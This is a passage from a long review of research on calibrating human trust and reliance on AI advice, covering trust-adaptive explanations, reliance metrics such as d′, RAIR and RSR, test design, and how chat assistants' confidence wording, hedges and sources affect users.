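| Storm, good, storm | 46%, 32%, 63% | 45%, 22%, 71% |

The cue made people use the drone more in good weather and less in storms. In the second sequence, people without the cue also adapted by the third period, so the cue may mainly speed up what they would eventually learn. Okamura tested the changes within each group but not the differences between groups, and the differences in d′ were small.

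In the other experiment, with 32 people in the analysis, participants steered a drone along a course and could take over from the autopilot at any moment. The software estimated their trust from the previous 12 seconds of steering. The main problem was that people trusted the autopilot too little. Without the cue, they steered by hand 67% of the time in the first period of good weather, when the autopilot steered better than they did. People with the cue strayed from the centre of the course by an average of 2.39 metres, compared with 3.51 metres without it (p = 0.06). The autopilot alone strayed by 2.72 metres and people steering alone by 3.06. These averages suggest complementary performance, but the sample was too small to establish it.

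In all three experiments, the researchers assumed that people were better than the machine in storms and worse in good weather, and checked this against people's performance. A real system would need estimates of how likely the person and the machine each are to be right. Choices are also an imperfect sign of trust, because someone may leave an inspection to the drone to save time, knowing that they would do it better themselves. Okamura and Yamada suggest multiplying the person's estimated chance of being right by a number below 1 when that person has other reasons to avoid manual work.

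### Changing the help when trust is very low or very high

Srinivasan and Thomason measured trust by asking people to rate their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Each participant worked through 30 cases. For each one, they answered, saw the AI's answer and confidence, gave a final answer, learned which answer was right and then rated their trust. The researchers simulated the AI so they could control its accuracy and calibration.

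| Task | People per group | People alone | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, calibrated AI | 30 | 67% | 71% |
| Science questions, overconfident AI | 30 | 67% | 64% |
| Doctors' diagnoses, calibrated AI | 20 | 74% | 71% |

The higher people rated their trust in the AI after one case, the more often they switched to its answer when they disagreed with it on the next. The correlations were 0.80 to 0.95 across the three settings, but they compare averages at each trust level, so they overstate how well a rating predicts any single decision.

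The researchers then changed the help according to the latest rating, using explanations written by the language model GPT-4o. The table compares people who received this help with people who saw only the AI's answer and confidence. It covers cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed and trust was in the range shown.

| Trust | Added help | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | Explanation supporting the AI's answer | Under-reliance fell by 13–31% and accuracy rose by 10–19% |
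| Above 8 | Counter-explanation giving one or two reasons why the AI might be wrong | Over-reliance fell by 10–23% and accuracy rose by 8–20% |
| Above 8 | 10-second pause after the advice appeared | Accuracy rose and inappropriate reliance fell |
| Below 5 | 10-second "AI is thinking..." message before the advice | No clear improvement |

Supporting explanations helped most with the overconfident AI, where low trust was most common. Showing explanations on every case was less effective. Always showing supporting explanations made doctors less accurate. With the overconfident AI, always showing counter-explanations made highly trusting people do worse than people who saw no explanations. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who always saw supporting explanations saw many misleading ones and stopped trusting the explanations.

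Overall accuracy was highest when the same person received both kinds of explanation, each at its own trust level, in the two settings where the researchers tried this. They tested the pause and the "thinking" message only on science questions with the calibrated AI. The pause, a form of cognitive forcing used here only when trust was high, gave people time to consider advice they could already see. The "thinking" message delayed the advice without adding to it, and it was untrue because the AI did no extra reasoning.

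In a final experiment, a real language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, answered the science questions. It produced ten chains of reasoning for each question, gave the most common answer and used the share of chains that agreed with that answer as its confidence. When someone's trust was low, they also saw a chain that supported the answer. When their trust was high, they saw a chain that reached the other answer, if there was one. Each group had 30 people.

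| Measure | Trust | Same help throughout | Help adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Below 5 or above 8 | 58.4% | 67.8% |
| Under-reliance | Below 5 | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Over-reliance | Above 8 | 56.4% | 42.4% |

The increase from 58.4% to 67.8% applies only to moments of extreme trust, so the improvement over all 30 cases would be smaller.

The groups are also hard to compare because adapted help may itself have changed people's trust, and therefore which cases counted as low or high trust. The low-trust cases in the two groups may then have come from different kinds of people. Some participants also contributed far more of these cases than others. When the researchers averaged the results of the simulated-AI experiments by person, the trends were similar, but most groups had fewer than ten people with enough cases at extreme trust.

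People who saw a supporting explanation also had to wait 15 seconds before giving their final answer. No low-trust group had the same wait without an explanation, so the extra time may account for some of the benefit.

### Estimating trust without asking

A clinic might not want to ask its doctors for a trust rating after every patient. Srinivasan and Thomason therefore tried to estimate trust from the record of each session. They used 45 sessions to fit the estimators and another 30 to test them.

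| Estimate of trust based on | Correlation with reported trust | F1, low trust | F1, high trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's accuracy on the last five cases | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| AI's accuracy minus the person's, over all cases so far | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Running average of the AI's results | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| The same, weighted by the AI's confidence | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Regression model of how trust changes after each case | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.39 |

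The running average starts at 0 and changes after each case:

new estimate = r × result + (1 − r) × old estimate

The result is 1 if the AI was right and −1 if it was wrong, and r sets how quickly the estimate changes. If r is 0.2, three right answers in a row raise the estimate from 0 to 0.49, and one wrong answer then lowers it to 0.19.

None of the methods is accurate enough for deciding when to intervene. An F1 of 0.5 could mean that the software misses half of the moments when trust is low and that half of its alarms are false. The highest correlation, 0.51, accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in reported trust.

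Asking people how much they trust the AI is more reliable, and it seems to do little harm. In a separate check, people who rated their trust after each case were 61.9% accurate, compared with 60.2% for people who did not. Both groups relied on the AI to a similar degree. A designer could ask for a rating every few cases to interrupt people less. People should also know what the ratings are for, since software that tracks trust could be used to manipulate them.

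More elaborate models might estimate trust better. A *cognitive model* simulates how people remember and decide. Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, modelled people who could use an automated assistant to search for objects in a drone's display. Their model decides by drawing on stored examples of past experience. It matched people's reliance well, and its estimate of the assistant's reliability followed people's ratings. Such a model can also predict how people's trust would change if the environment changed.

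A *hidden-state model* treats trust as something the software can't observe directly but can infer from behaviour. Suppose the software starts with a 50% estimate that a doctor's trust is low, and the doctor then rejects a diagnosis that turns out to be right. In Srinivasan and Thomason's study, doctors did this 68% of the time when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. The odds of low trust therefore become 0.68 ÷ 0.40 = 1.7 to 1, a probability of 63%. A second such rejection would raise it to 74% if the doctor's trust had not changed in between, though a full model would include the chance that it had. One or two decisions reveal little about trust, which may be why simple estimators do poorly. Methods that use the whole sequence of decisions do better. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* found this with recurrent neural networks, which carry information forward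 from earlier interactions.

A *control model* works like a thermostat, measuring how far trust is from a target and choosing an action to bring it closer. This requires knowing the current level of trust and how much each action changes it. Okamura and Yamada's cue responds to a yes-or-no judgement and does not guarantee that behaviour will settle at the right level. They suggest using control theory to develop a version that treats trust as a matter of degree.

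### Subtracting trustworthiness from trust

An obvious target for such a system is the AI's actual trustworthiness. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that estimates a person's trust and its own trustworthiness on the same scale from 0 to 1, then subtracts:

gap = estimated trust − estimated trustworthiness

It counts as over-trust when the estimate of a person's trust exceeds the estimate of the chatbot's trustworthiness by more than a small threshold, and as under-trust when it falls short by more than the same amount. The trust estimate depends mainly on whether people accept the chatbot's answers, and partly on their own ratings. The trustworthiness estimate depends on a researcher's judgement of good and bad events during the session.

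Fifteen people used the chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks, making 144 recorded steps. The trustworthiness estimate started at 0.925, the underlying model's score on a general knowledge test. Estimated trust started at an average of 0.658, which was 0.267 lower. The thresholds were only 0.06 to 0.08, so the software classed every participant as under-trusting before the chatbot had answered any questions.

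The thresholds also failed to trigger more responses on riskier tasks. Legal tasks had the strictest threshold because their risks were highest, but they triggered a response on 64% of steps, compared with 82% for financial tasks.

The responses did little to change trust. When trust was too high, a standard warning alone left the trust estimate unchanged on 21 of 26 steps. Correcting the chatbot's answer narrowed the gap between the trust and trustworthiness estimates on all six occasions, but by raising the trustworthiness estimate. Ding and colleagues conclude that the difference between the two estimates is not enough to act on, because it doesn't show which side is wrong or what would change it. Their study tested the software and was too small to show how people in general would respond.

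Like a threshold rule, the subtraction leaves out the person's own ability. A gap of zero means the person judges the AI correctly, but it doesn't mean they should follow it.

### When high trust is justified

Srinivasan and Thomason raise a similar objection to their own method. Their software treats any trust rating above 8 as a problem, but high trust may be appropriate when the AI is much more accurate than the person.

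The experiments suited a trigger that uses trust alone, because people and the AI had similar accuracy. On science questions with the calibrated AI, people were right 67% of the time and the AI 71%. If their errors were independent, the AI would be right in about 55% of disagreements, so accepting too much advice would be about as harmful as accepting too little.

If the AI is right 90% of the time and the person 60%, the AI is right in 36 of every 42 disagreements. Suppose a counter-explanation makes people 10 percentage points less likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it is right or wrong. For every 100 questions, they would avoid 0.6 errors and make 3.6 new ones.

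A better trigger would use the person's trust to estimate whether they are likely to follow or reject the AI's advice, and the comparison rule to decide whether doing so would be a mistake in this case. The table applies this trigger to a yes-or-no question in four situations, again assuming independent errors.

| Trust | AI's chance of being right | Person's chance | AI right in disagreements | Trigger using trust alone | Combined trigger |
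|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 85% | 60% | 79% | Supporting explanation | Supporting explanation |
| 3 | 55% | 75% | 29% | Supporting explanation | No added help |
| 9 | 85% | 60% | 79% | Counter-explanation or pause | No added help |
| 9 | 55% | 75% | 29% | Counter-explanation or pause | Counter-explanation or pause |

The two triggers differ in the middle rows, where the person's level of trust already leads them towards the answer more likely to be right. Intervening there could still help if it made people much better at telling right advice from wrong. In the second row, a supporting explanation would have to increase acceptance of right answers by more than 2.5 times as many percentage points as acceptance of wrong ones. In the third row, a counter-explanation would have to reduce acceptance of wrong answers by more than 3.8 times as many percentage points as acceptance of right ones.

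When the person and the AI are about equally likely to be right, a trigger based on trust alone is still reasonable. The combined trigger matters most when one is much more likely to be right than the other. However, it needs three estimates, and nobody has tested it on people. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest only that future triggers take account of the AI's and the person's confidence.

A designer could also predict the effect of the help directly, without estimating trust. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* describes Pred-RC, a method that predicts how likely someone is to rely on the AI with and without a cue about the AI's confidence, then uses the two predictions to decide whether to show the cue. Software that combined this method with the comparison rule could show the cue when it would move the person towards relying on whichever is more likely to be right, themselves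 or the AI.

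## Testing whether trust has become better calibrated

A new design can raise accuracy without helping people tell good advice from bad. Suppose users and an AI disagree on 200 yes-or-no cases, and the AI is right in 120 of them. At first, users accept half of all its advice, right or wrong. They gain 60 right answers from the AI and keep 40 of their own, which makes 100. The designer then tries two new screens:

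- Design A raises acceptance to 70% for both right and wrong advice. Users gain 84 right answers from the AI and keep 24 of their own, which makes 108.
- Design B raises acceptance of right advice to 70% and lowers acceptance of wrong advice to 30%. Users gain 84 right answers from the AI and keep 56 of their own, which makes 140.

Both designs raise accuracy, but only Design B makes trust better calibrated. Users of Design A still accept right and wrong advice equally often, and they gain only because the AI is right in most of the disagreements. They would have got 120 answers right by accepting every recommendation, more than they get with Design A. If the AI had been right in only 80 of the 200 disagreements, Design A would have lowered their score from 100 to 92.

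### What the common measures miss

Suppose the 200 disagreements come from a test of 500 cases. In the other 300, users' first answers matched the AI's, and both were right in 240 of them. Researchers would usually report some of these measures:

- *agreement rate* = final answers that match the AI's ÷ all answers
- *switch rate* = answers changed to the AI's ÷ initial disagreements
- *over-reliance* = right first answers changed to the AI's wrong one ÷ initial disagreements
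- *under-reliance* = wrong first answers kept despite right advice ÷ initial disagreements
- *relative AI reliance* (RAIR) = right advice adopted ÷ cases where the AI was right and the first answer wrong
- *relative self-reliance* (RSR) = wrong advice rejected ÷ cases where the AI was wrong and the first answer right

| Measure | Before | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 80% | 88% | 82% |
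| Switch rate | 50% | 70% | 54% |
| Over-reliance | 20% | 28% | 12% |
| Under-reliance | 30% | 18% | 18% |
| RAIR | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| RSR | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| Accuracy in disagreements | 50% | 54% | 70% |

A user whose final answer matches the AI's may not have followed its advice, because they may have reached the same answer on their own. Before the redesign, users' final answers match the AI's in 400 cases, but in 300 of those they had chosen the same answer before seeing any advice. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* reports a comparison distorted in this way. People who saw correct advice from the start seemed to agree with it more than people who answered first, but those who answered first had already given the AI's answer in 89% of the cases where it was right. Once the researchers took those cases into account, the people who answered first showed the higher agreement.

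Some definitions of over-reliance have the same problem. According to Raees and Papangelis, 10 of the 22 studies they reviewed used a "traditional" view, which also counts cases where the user and the AI were both wrong from the start. In the example, this view would make users seem to over-rely in 100 of the 140 cases where the AI was wrong, or 71%, although the AI changed their minds in only 40.

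The switch rate excludes coincidences but doesn't measure whether the advice was right, so Design A appears to do far more than Design B. Over-reliance and under-reliance account for this, but they should be read together, because the two designs look equal on under-reliance alone. Both are calculated as a share of all disagreements, so they also depend on how often the AI is wrong. If it had been wrong in 20 of the 200 disagreements, users who accepted half of its advice would have an over-reliance rate of 5%.

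*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) introduced RAIR and RSR to avoid these problems. In the experiment, 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, saw an AI's verdict and could then change their answer. Some also saw highlighted words that had influenced the verdict.

| | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 29.6% | 71.9% |
| Verdict with highlighted words | 38.9% | 69.5% |

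Schemmer and colleagues took the 71.9% RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But the same people rejected 70% of the right advice, so they mostly kept their own answers whether the AI was right or wrong. Someone who never listens to the AI would have a perfect RSR, so both figures are needed to show whether a person can tell right advice from wrong.

### Separating judgement from willingness

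Signal detection theory does this with two numbers. Sensitivity is d′, introduced earlier, which compares how often users accept right opposing advice (R) and wrong opposing advice (W). Bias uses the same two rates and the same conversion, z:

c = −½ × [z(R) + z(W)]

A negative c means that users lean towards accepting advice, whether it is right or wrong. Design A changes only the bias, c, from 0 to −0.52, while Design B changes only the sensitivity, d′, from 0 to 1.05. In the hotel-review experiment, d′ calculated from the group averages was about 0.04 without highlighted words and 0.23 with them. The highlighting may have helped a little, but people in both groups barely distinguished right advice from wrong.

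A bias of zero is not always best. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes over-reliance as a criterion that is too lenient for the stakes, so the best bias depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. It also depends on how often the AI is right. With the same sensitivity, users of Design B could get about 143 correct answers instead of 140 by accepting 82% of correct advice and 45% of wrong advice, even though they would be over-relying more.

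Small samples can make d′ hard to calculate. A user who accepts none of five wrong recommendations has a rate of 0, for which z is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number accepted and 1 to the number of recommendations, giving 0.5 ÷ 6, or 8%. Pooling users can also understate their ability to tell right advice from wrong. Suppose one user accepts 90% of right advice and 60% of wrong, and another accepts 40% and 10%. Each has a d′ of about 1.03, but their average rates of 65% and 35% give only 0.77. Estimating d′ for each person is better, as is using a statistical model that allows for different biases.

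Real designs often resemble Design A. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised a combined score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people did not override wrong advice more often with explanations (37.7%) than without them (40.0%), and the effect of explanations on how often people followed advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. The opposite shift also happens. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites a study in which three interventions reduced over-reliance on language models in at least some versions but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance.

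### Comparing users with the best they could have done

None of these measures shows how well users could have done with the information on the screen. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares users with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and applies the comparison rule perfectly. Unlike the bandit's regret-based distance, this benchmark does not penalize users for cases where both parties were wrong.

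The framework uses four scores:

- the *baseline*, from always following whichever party is more accurate overall
- the *benchmark*, from the ideal decision-maker
- the *constrained benchmark*, from an ideal decision-maker who has to accept as much opposing advice as the users did
- the users' actual score

It then splits the users' shortfall into two parts:

reliance loss = (benchmark − constrained benchmark) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

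discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − actual score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

Reliance loss comes from accepting too much or too little advice overall, and discrimination loss comes from accepting it in the wrong cases.

Suppose the AI's confidence was high in 100 of the 200 disagreements, and it was right in 85 of them. In the other 100, its confidence was low and it was right in 35. Always following the AI gives a baseline of 120 correct decisions. The ideal decision-maker follows it only when its confidence is high and gets 85 + 65 = 150.

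| | Before | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual score | 100 | 108 | 140 |
| Constrained benchmark | 150 | 138 | 147.6 |
| Reliance loss | 0 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Discrimination loss | 1.67 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

Before the redesign, users had no reliance loss because they accepted advice in half of the disagreements, exactly as often as the ideal decision-maker. But they were no better than chance at choosing when to accept it. The right overall amount of reliance is therefore little evidence, by itself, that trust is well calibrated.

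Discrimination loss can also mislead. It decreases under Design A even though users are no better at telling right advice from wrong, because accepting more advice leaves less room to choose badly. Someone who accepted everything would have no discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a change aimed at one loss will probably affect the other. It makes sense to report d′ alongside both losses.

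The framework can change how researchers interpret an experiment. In the law-school admission questions from the 2020 study of explanations, users accepted more advice than was ideal, and the original researchers suspected that this over-reliance had cancelled out the benefit of explanations. Guo and colleagues found that the excess reduced performance very little, and that most of the lost performance came from accepting advice on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even an ideal decision-maker would barely have beaten it, so the experiment could hardly have produced complementary performance, regardless of the interface.

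The benchmark is hard to calculate when every case is unique, as with written reviews. Guo and colleagues calculate an upper bound by treating each outcome as predictable and a lower bound by grouping similar cases together. The framework also assumes that people choose either their own answer or the AI's, but numerical estimates can fall in between. For those, researchers often use the *weight of advice*, which is the change in a person's estimate divided by the gap between their first estimate and the advice. Someone who moves from 40% to 45% after seeing advice of 60% has a weight of 0.25. Like the switch rate, this measure does not account for whether the advice was right.

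### Designing a sound test

To find out whether a new design works, a designer needs several groups who see comparable cases:

- *People alone* show whether advice helps at all.
- *People with the AI's answer and confidence* show whether the new design adds anything to the simplest alternative.
- *People with the new design* provide the result to compare with the others.

The AI's score on the same cases shows whether people would have done better by accepting all its advice. If the design treats some cases differently, another group should get the same treatment on randomly chosen cases. Otherwise, a gain might come from the treatment itself rather than from choosing the cases well.

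A test of calibration needs an AI whose errors do not depend on the participant's answers. In *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, the AI always recommended the option the participant had not chosen, so it was wrong whenever the participant was right. According to the paper, this design could not directly test whether people adjust their reliance to the AI's accuracy.

A test also needs enough cases where the AI is wrong and the person is right, and these are scarce. They made up about 13% of cases in the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, so a session of 40 cases would contain about five. The number needed for an 80% chance of detecting a change, at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly

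n = 7.84 × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

for each design, where p₁ and p₂ are the old and new rates of accepting wrong advice. A fall from 50% to 30% requires about 90 cases per design, and a fall from 50% to 45% requires about 1,560.

These numbers are right only if every answer is independent, but one person's answers tend to resemble each other. The designer should therefore multiply n by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of relevant cases per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's answers. With five cases each and a correlation of 0.2, detecting the larger fall requires about 33 people per design, and detecting the smaller one requires about 560. The studies reviewed by Raees and Papangelis had 309 people on average, so a typical study with two groups could easily miss a fall of 5 points.

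The analysis should also test directly whether the design affects right and wrong advice differently. A significant rise in RAIR and a non-significant fall in RSR do not show this, because the fall may be just as large but harder to detect.

Schemmer and colleagues fit more AI errors into a short session by selecting 16 reviews on which their AI was right only 50% of the time, compared with 86% in general. A designer who does this can put the measured acceptance rates into the advised-accuracy formula to predict results at the AI's real error rate. The prediction may be too pessimistic, since people who keep seeing an AI fail may stop accepting its good advice.

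Stakes matter because people weigh the effort of checking against the consequences of a mistake. Raees and Papangelis note that people have more reason to check for an unprofessional email to their boss than for a misjudged tweet. Participants were novices in 20 of their 22 studies, and about a third of the studies simulated the AI. A hospital would learn more by testing its own doctors on past cases with known diagnoses, using a score that penalises a missed cancer more than an unnecessary biopsy.

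One session may not show how people will behave later. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, followed people before, during and after a phase in which the AI gave worse advice. They also told some participants to stay sceptical and review each piece of advice, which made those participants perform worse. Counting only rejected errors would not have shown this effect. A designer can also repeat the test after some weeks of ordinary use.

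### How asking for a first answer changes reliance

Most of these measures need the person's first answer, and 20 of the 22 studies in the review collected one. But asking for a first answer changes how people use the advice. Schemmer and colleagues warn that people who have already worked on a case are mentally prepared for the advice and may stick to their first answer. The researchers suspect this contributed to the low RAIR they measured.

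In the third experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalyzed, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's recommendation with the question, while others answered before seeing it. The two groups were about equally accurate, but those who answered first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first seems to have brought the amount of reliance closer to the ideal without helping people choose the right cases in which to rely on the AI.

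If the finished system will show advice immediately, a test that asks for first answers is therefore testing a different system. There are several ways round this, each with a drawback:

- *Collect the first answers on another day.* Peters and Scharlau had people classify the same images without the AI between one and nine days earlier. However, people sometimes change their minds without any advice. On a two-option task, someone who would change 10% of answers anyway will seem to adopt 10% of opposing advice. A group that answers twice without the AI can show how large this effect is.
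- *Use a control group.* Berger and colleagues inferred acceptance rates in this way for some datasets. It shows how a group behaves but not which individuals changed their minds.
- *Predict the first answer.* Schemmer and colleagues suggest a model trained on answers that people gave without AI. The decision rules from the income study predicted about 80% of such answers, so about one in five of the supposed first answers would be wrong.

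Designers can also ask a random half of users for their own answer before showing them the AI's advice. Comparing the two halves' final answers shows how much asking first affects accuracy.

### Whether trust adds anything to reliance

If decisions are what matter, a designer might measure reliance and ignore trust. Raees and Papangelis come close to this view in their April 2026 review, arguing that trust ratings capture how people see a system but not whether they rely on it appropriately. People can trust an AI highly because it tends to agree with them, or distrust it but have to use it. *Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice* likewise judges people by whether their reliance changes with the quality of the advice, not by how much they trust it.

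Good evidence supports this position. Schemmer and colleagues found that people who trusted the AI more adopted more of its correct advice but rejected less of its wrong advice, so a general increase in trust would work like Design A. In Peters and Scharlau's experiments, self-reported trust even rose after the AI's advice had got worse.

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, make a broader objection. They imagine a hiker at a fork in a trail as a storm approaches. An AI correctly says the left path is shorter, and the hiker takes it. The path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. By the measures above, the advice was right and the hiker was right to follow it. But distance was the wrong thing to ask about, and waiting or turning back might have been better than taking either path.

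Benk and Sokol distinguish *small-world* problems, where the options and outcomes are known, from *large-world* problems, where some of them are unknown or unknowable. Calibrating trust requires a correct answer to compare the advice with, and a decision whose goals and options stay fixed. In a large-world problem, people may still be working out what they want, and talking to the AI may change their goals. Benk and Sokol would prefer that the AI also help people work out their goals and options and choose how to decide. They say Guo and colleagues' framework works only because it starts after someone has settled those questions.

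This objection applies to reliance as much as to trust, so it gives no reason to prefer one to the other, but it does limit where any of these tests make sense. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that personal and moral advice may have no single correct answer, and without one nobody can count over-reliance. Benk and Sokol themselves accept that calibrating trust is useful for well-defined problems, and that it is difficult to judge a decision by its process. Few people would call the hike a success just because the hiker had thought it through well.

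The best argument for measuring trust is that it helps to explain and predict reliance. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who scored higher on a trust scale followed the AI's advice more often, with a correlation of 0.43. This is much stronger than the average of 0.13 in Patton's review, but it leaves more than 80% of the variation in reliance unexplained. Trust ratings were also useful in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments, where they helped software choose which kind of assistance to show.

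*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a study of dermatologists, notes that distrust can also make people reject a system altogether. Doctors who stop using the program drop out of its reliance figures, which could then look excellent because only satisfied users remain.

Reliance data alone cannot show why someone rejects good advice. One doctor may underestimate the AI, while another judges it correctly but overestimates their own skill. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their discrimination loss combines these two mistakes. The first doctor needs better information about the AI, and the second needs feedback on their own diagnoses.

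*Quantifying Calibration* (Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned study in which people play a game sorting puzzle pieces and can hand over any share of the work to a robot. A first round without the robot sets the speed at which each person can sort 80% of the pieces. In later rounds, the robot can sort 20%, 50% or 80% of them. After every 20 pieces, people rate how much they trust the robot and how much they trust themselves. The researchers used a power calculation to choose a sample size of about 100 people.

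A designer can ask people how likely the AI is to be right on each case and compare their answers with the results, using the same measures as for the AI's own confidence. If people recognise wrong advice but accept it anyway, they are failing to act on their beliefs, and another explanation of the AI's weaknesses will probably not help. Accurate estimates are not enough to show that a design works, because people's decisions also have to improve.

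## Applying the method to chat assistants

Most of the experiments so far gave people one question with a few possible answers, one of which was right. A chat assistant asked about a symptom or a tenancy agreement replies with several paragraphs. The comparison rule still applies to each claim that matters, because either the person or the assistant is more likely to be right about it. But a conversation lacks much of the information a designer would use to estimate which one.

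| What is missing | What can stand in for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed list of answers | Several replies to the same question, grouped by meaning | Misses errors the model makes every time |
| One answer per reply | A separate estimate for each claim the decision depends on | Someone has to pick out those claims |
| The user's unaided answer | Asking what the user thinks, and how they know | The assistant may simply agree with it |
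| Feedback on who was right | Sources or calculations the user can check at once | Few people check them |

A single confidence figure doesn't work well for a long reply. If a reply makes ten independent claims and each has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%. But for a user whose decision depends on only one of those claims, the relevant figure is still 95%.

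An assistant could guess what the user knows, but language models may be poor at this. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) tested GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, on predicting whether learners would get individual steps of a problem right. It overestimated their chances by 33 percentage points on average, and by 47 when it had more context. Its predictions hardly correlated with the results (r = 0.03 and 0.10). Asking the user is safer, especially asking how they know, because someone who has just read a figure off a meter is more likely to be right than someone who half remembers it.

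An earlier experiment showed that, without feedback, people can go on believing an assistant that is always wrong, so the designer has to test the assistant in advance.

### Matching the wording to the confidence

Most assistants don't show the probability that an answer is right, so users judge this from how the answer is written. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much information this loses. They asked people to read a model's answer and explanation and estimate the chance that the answer was right, then compared these estimates with the probability the model had assigned to the answer.

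| Model and questions | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but people reading the explanations did little better than chance at telling which answers were right. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors.

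In a second experiment, 179 people saw replies that opened with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People were more confident when the phrase expressed more certainty. The researchers then looked only at the replies whose phrase matched the model's real confidence. For these replies, people's estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. This analysis reused existing ratings, so no participant had used an assistant whose wording always matched its confidence.

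Matching the wording did not make people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Most participants had no specialist knowledge, and when they rejected the model's answer they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. As in the income experiment, people who doubted the AI had no better answer of their own. For a lay person with a medical question, the best alternative to the AI's answer will usually be another source, so a hedge is more useful if it includes where to look.

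Small differences in phrasing can have large effects. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, measured how often people relied on answers that began in different ways:

| Opening words | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

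All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so the exact order of the middle phrases may be due to chance. A designer could choose three or four phrases, test them on real users and use each only for one range of the model's recalibrated confidence.

### Hedges that carry no information

It also matters whose doubt the hedge expresses. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Some also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right on half the questions. In two groups, a randomly chosen half of the AI's answers carried a hedge.

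| | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58% | 74% |
| AI without hedges | 81% | 64% |
| AI with general hedges ("It's not clear, but...") | 78% | 68% |
| AI with first-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but...") | 75% | 73% |

Only the first-person hedges improved accuracy significantly over the AI without hedges. They also made people less willing to use the system.

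People without the AI did best. They reported searching the internet for about 93% of the questions, compared with 19% for people who saw the AI without hedges. The AI had largely replaced internet searches, which worked better. When the AI's answer was right, seeing it raised people's accuracy from 78% to 89%, and when it was wrong, seeing it lowered their accuracy from 65% to 33%. If those effects stayed the same, a more accurate AI would start to help once it was right about 75% of the time.

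The hedges were random, so people could not use them to tell which answers to doubt. They worked because the AI was wrong so often that almost any extra caution helped. A first-person hedge lowered people's accuracy by about 3 points when the AI was right and raised it by about 8 when it was wrong. On those rough figures, random hedging would do more harm than good if the AI were right more than about 74% of the time, so an accurate assistant would give worse advice by hedging everything.

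### Explanations and sources

Assistants usually justify their answers, and many add links. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of both on 308 people, using an AI that was right half the time. The questions were hard trivia that fewer than half of people in a pilot study had answered correctly. The last column below shows people's estimated accuracy with an AI that is right 90% of the time, based on the measured results.

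| What came with the answer | People right when the AI was right | People right when the AI was wrong | Estimate for a 90% accurate AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 22% | 63% |
| Explanation | 78% | 17% | 72% |
| Sources | 73% | 32% | 69% |
| Both | 80% | 23% | 74% |

Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources alone made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. By this arithmetic, though, giving sources alone is better than giving sources with an explanation only if the AI is right less than about 57% of the time. An assistant could therefore give an explanation and sources when it is confident, and sources alone when it is not. The fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues is consistent with this, since search results without the AI's verdict were the most useful help on the cases where the AI was least certain.

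The sources in this experiment were real and mostly accurate, and invented links would probably do harm. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't, though people who click may be more careful anyway.

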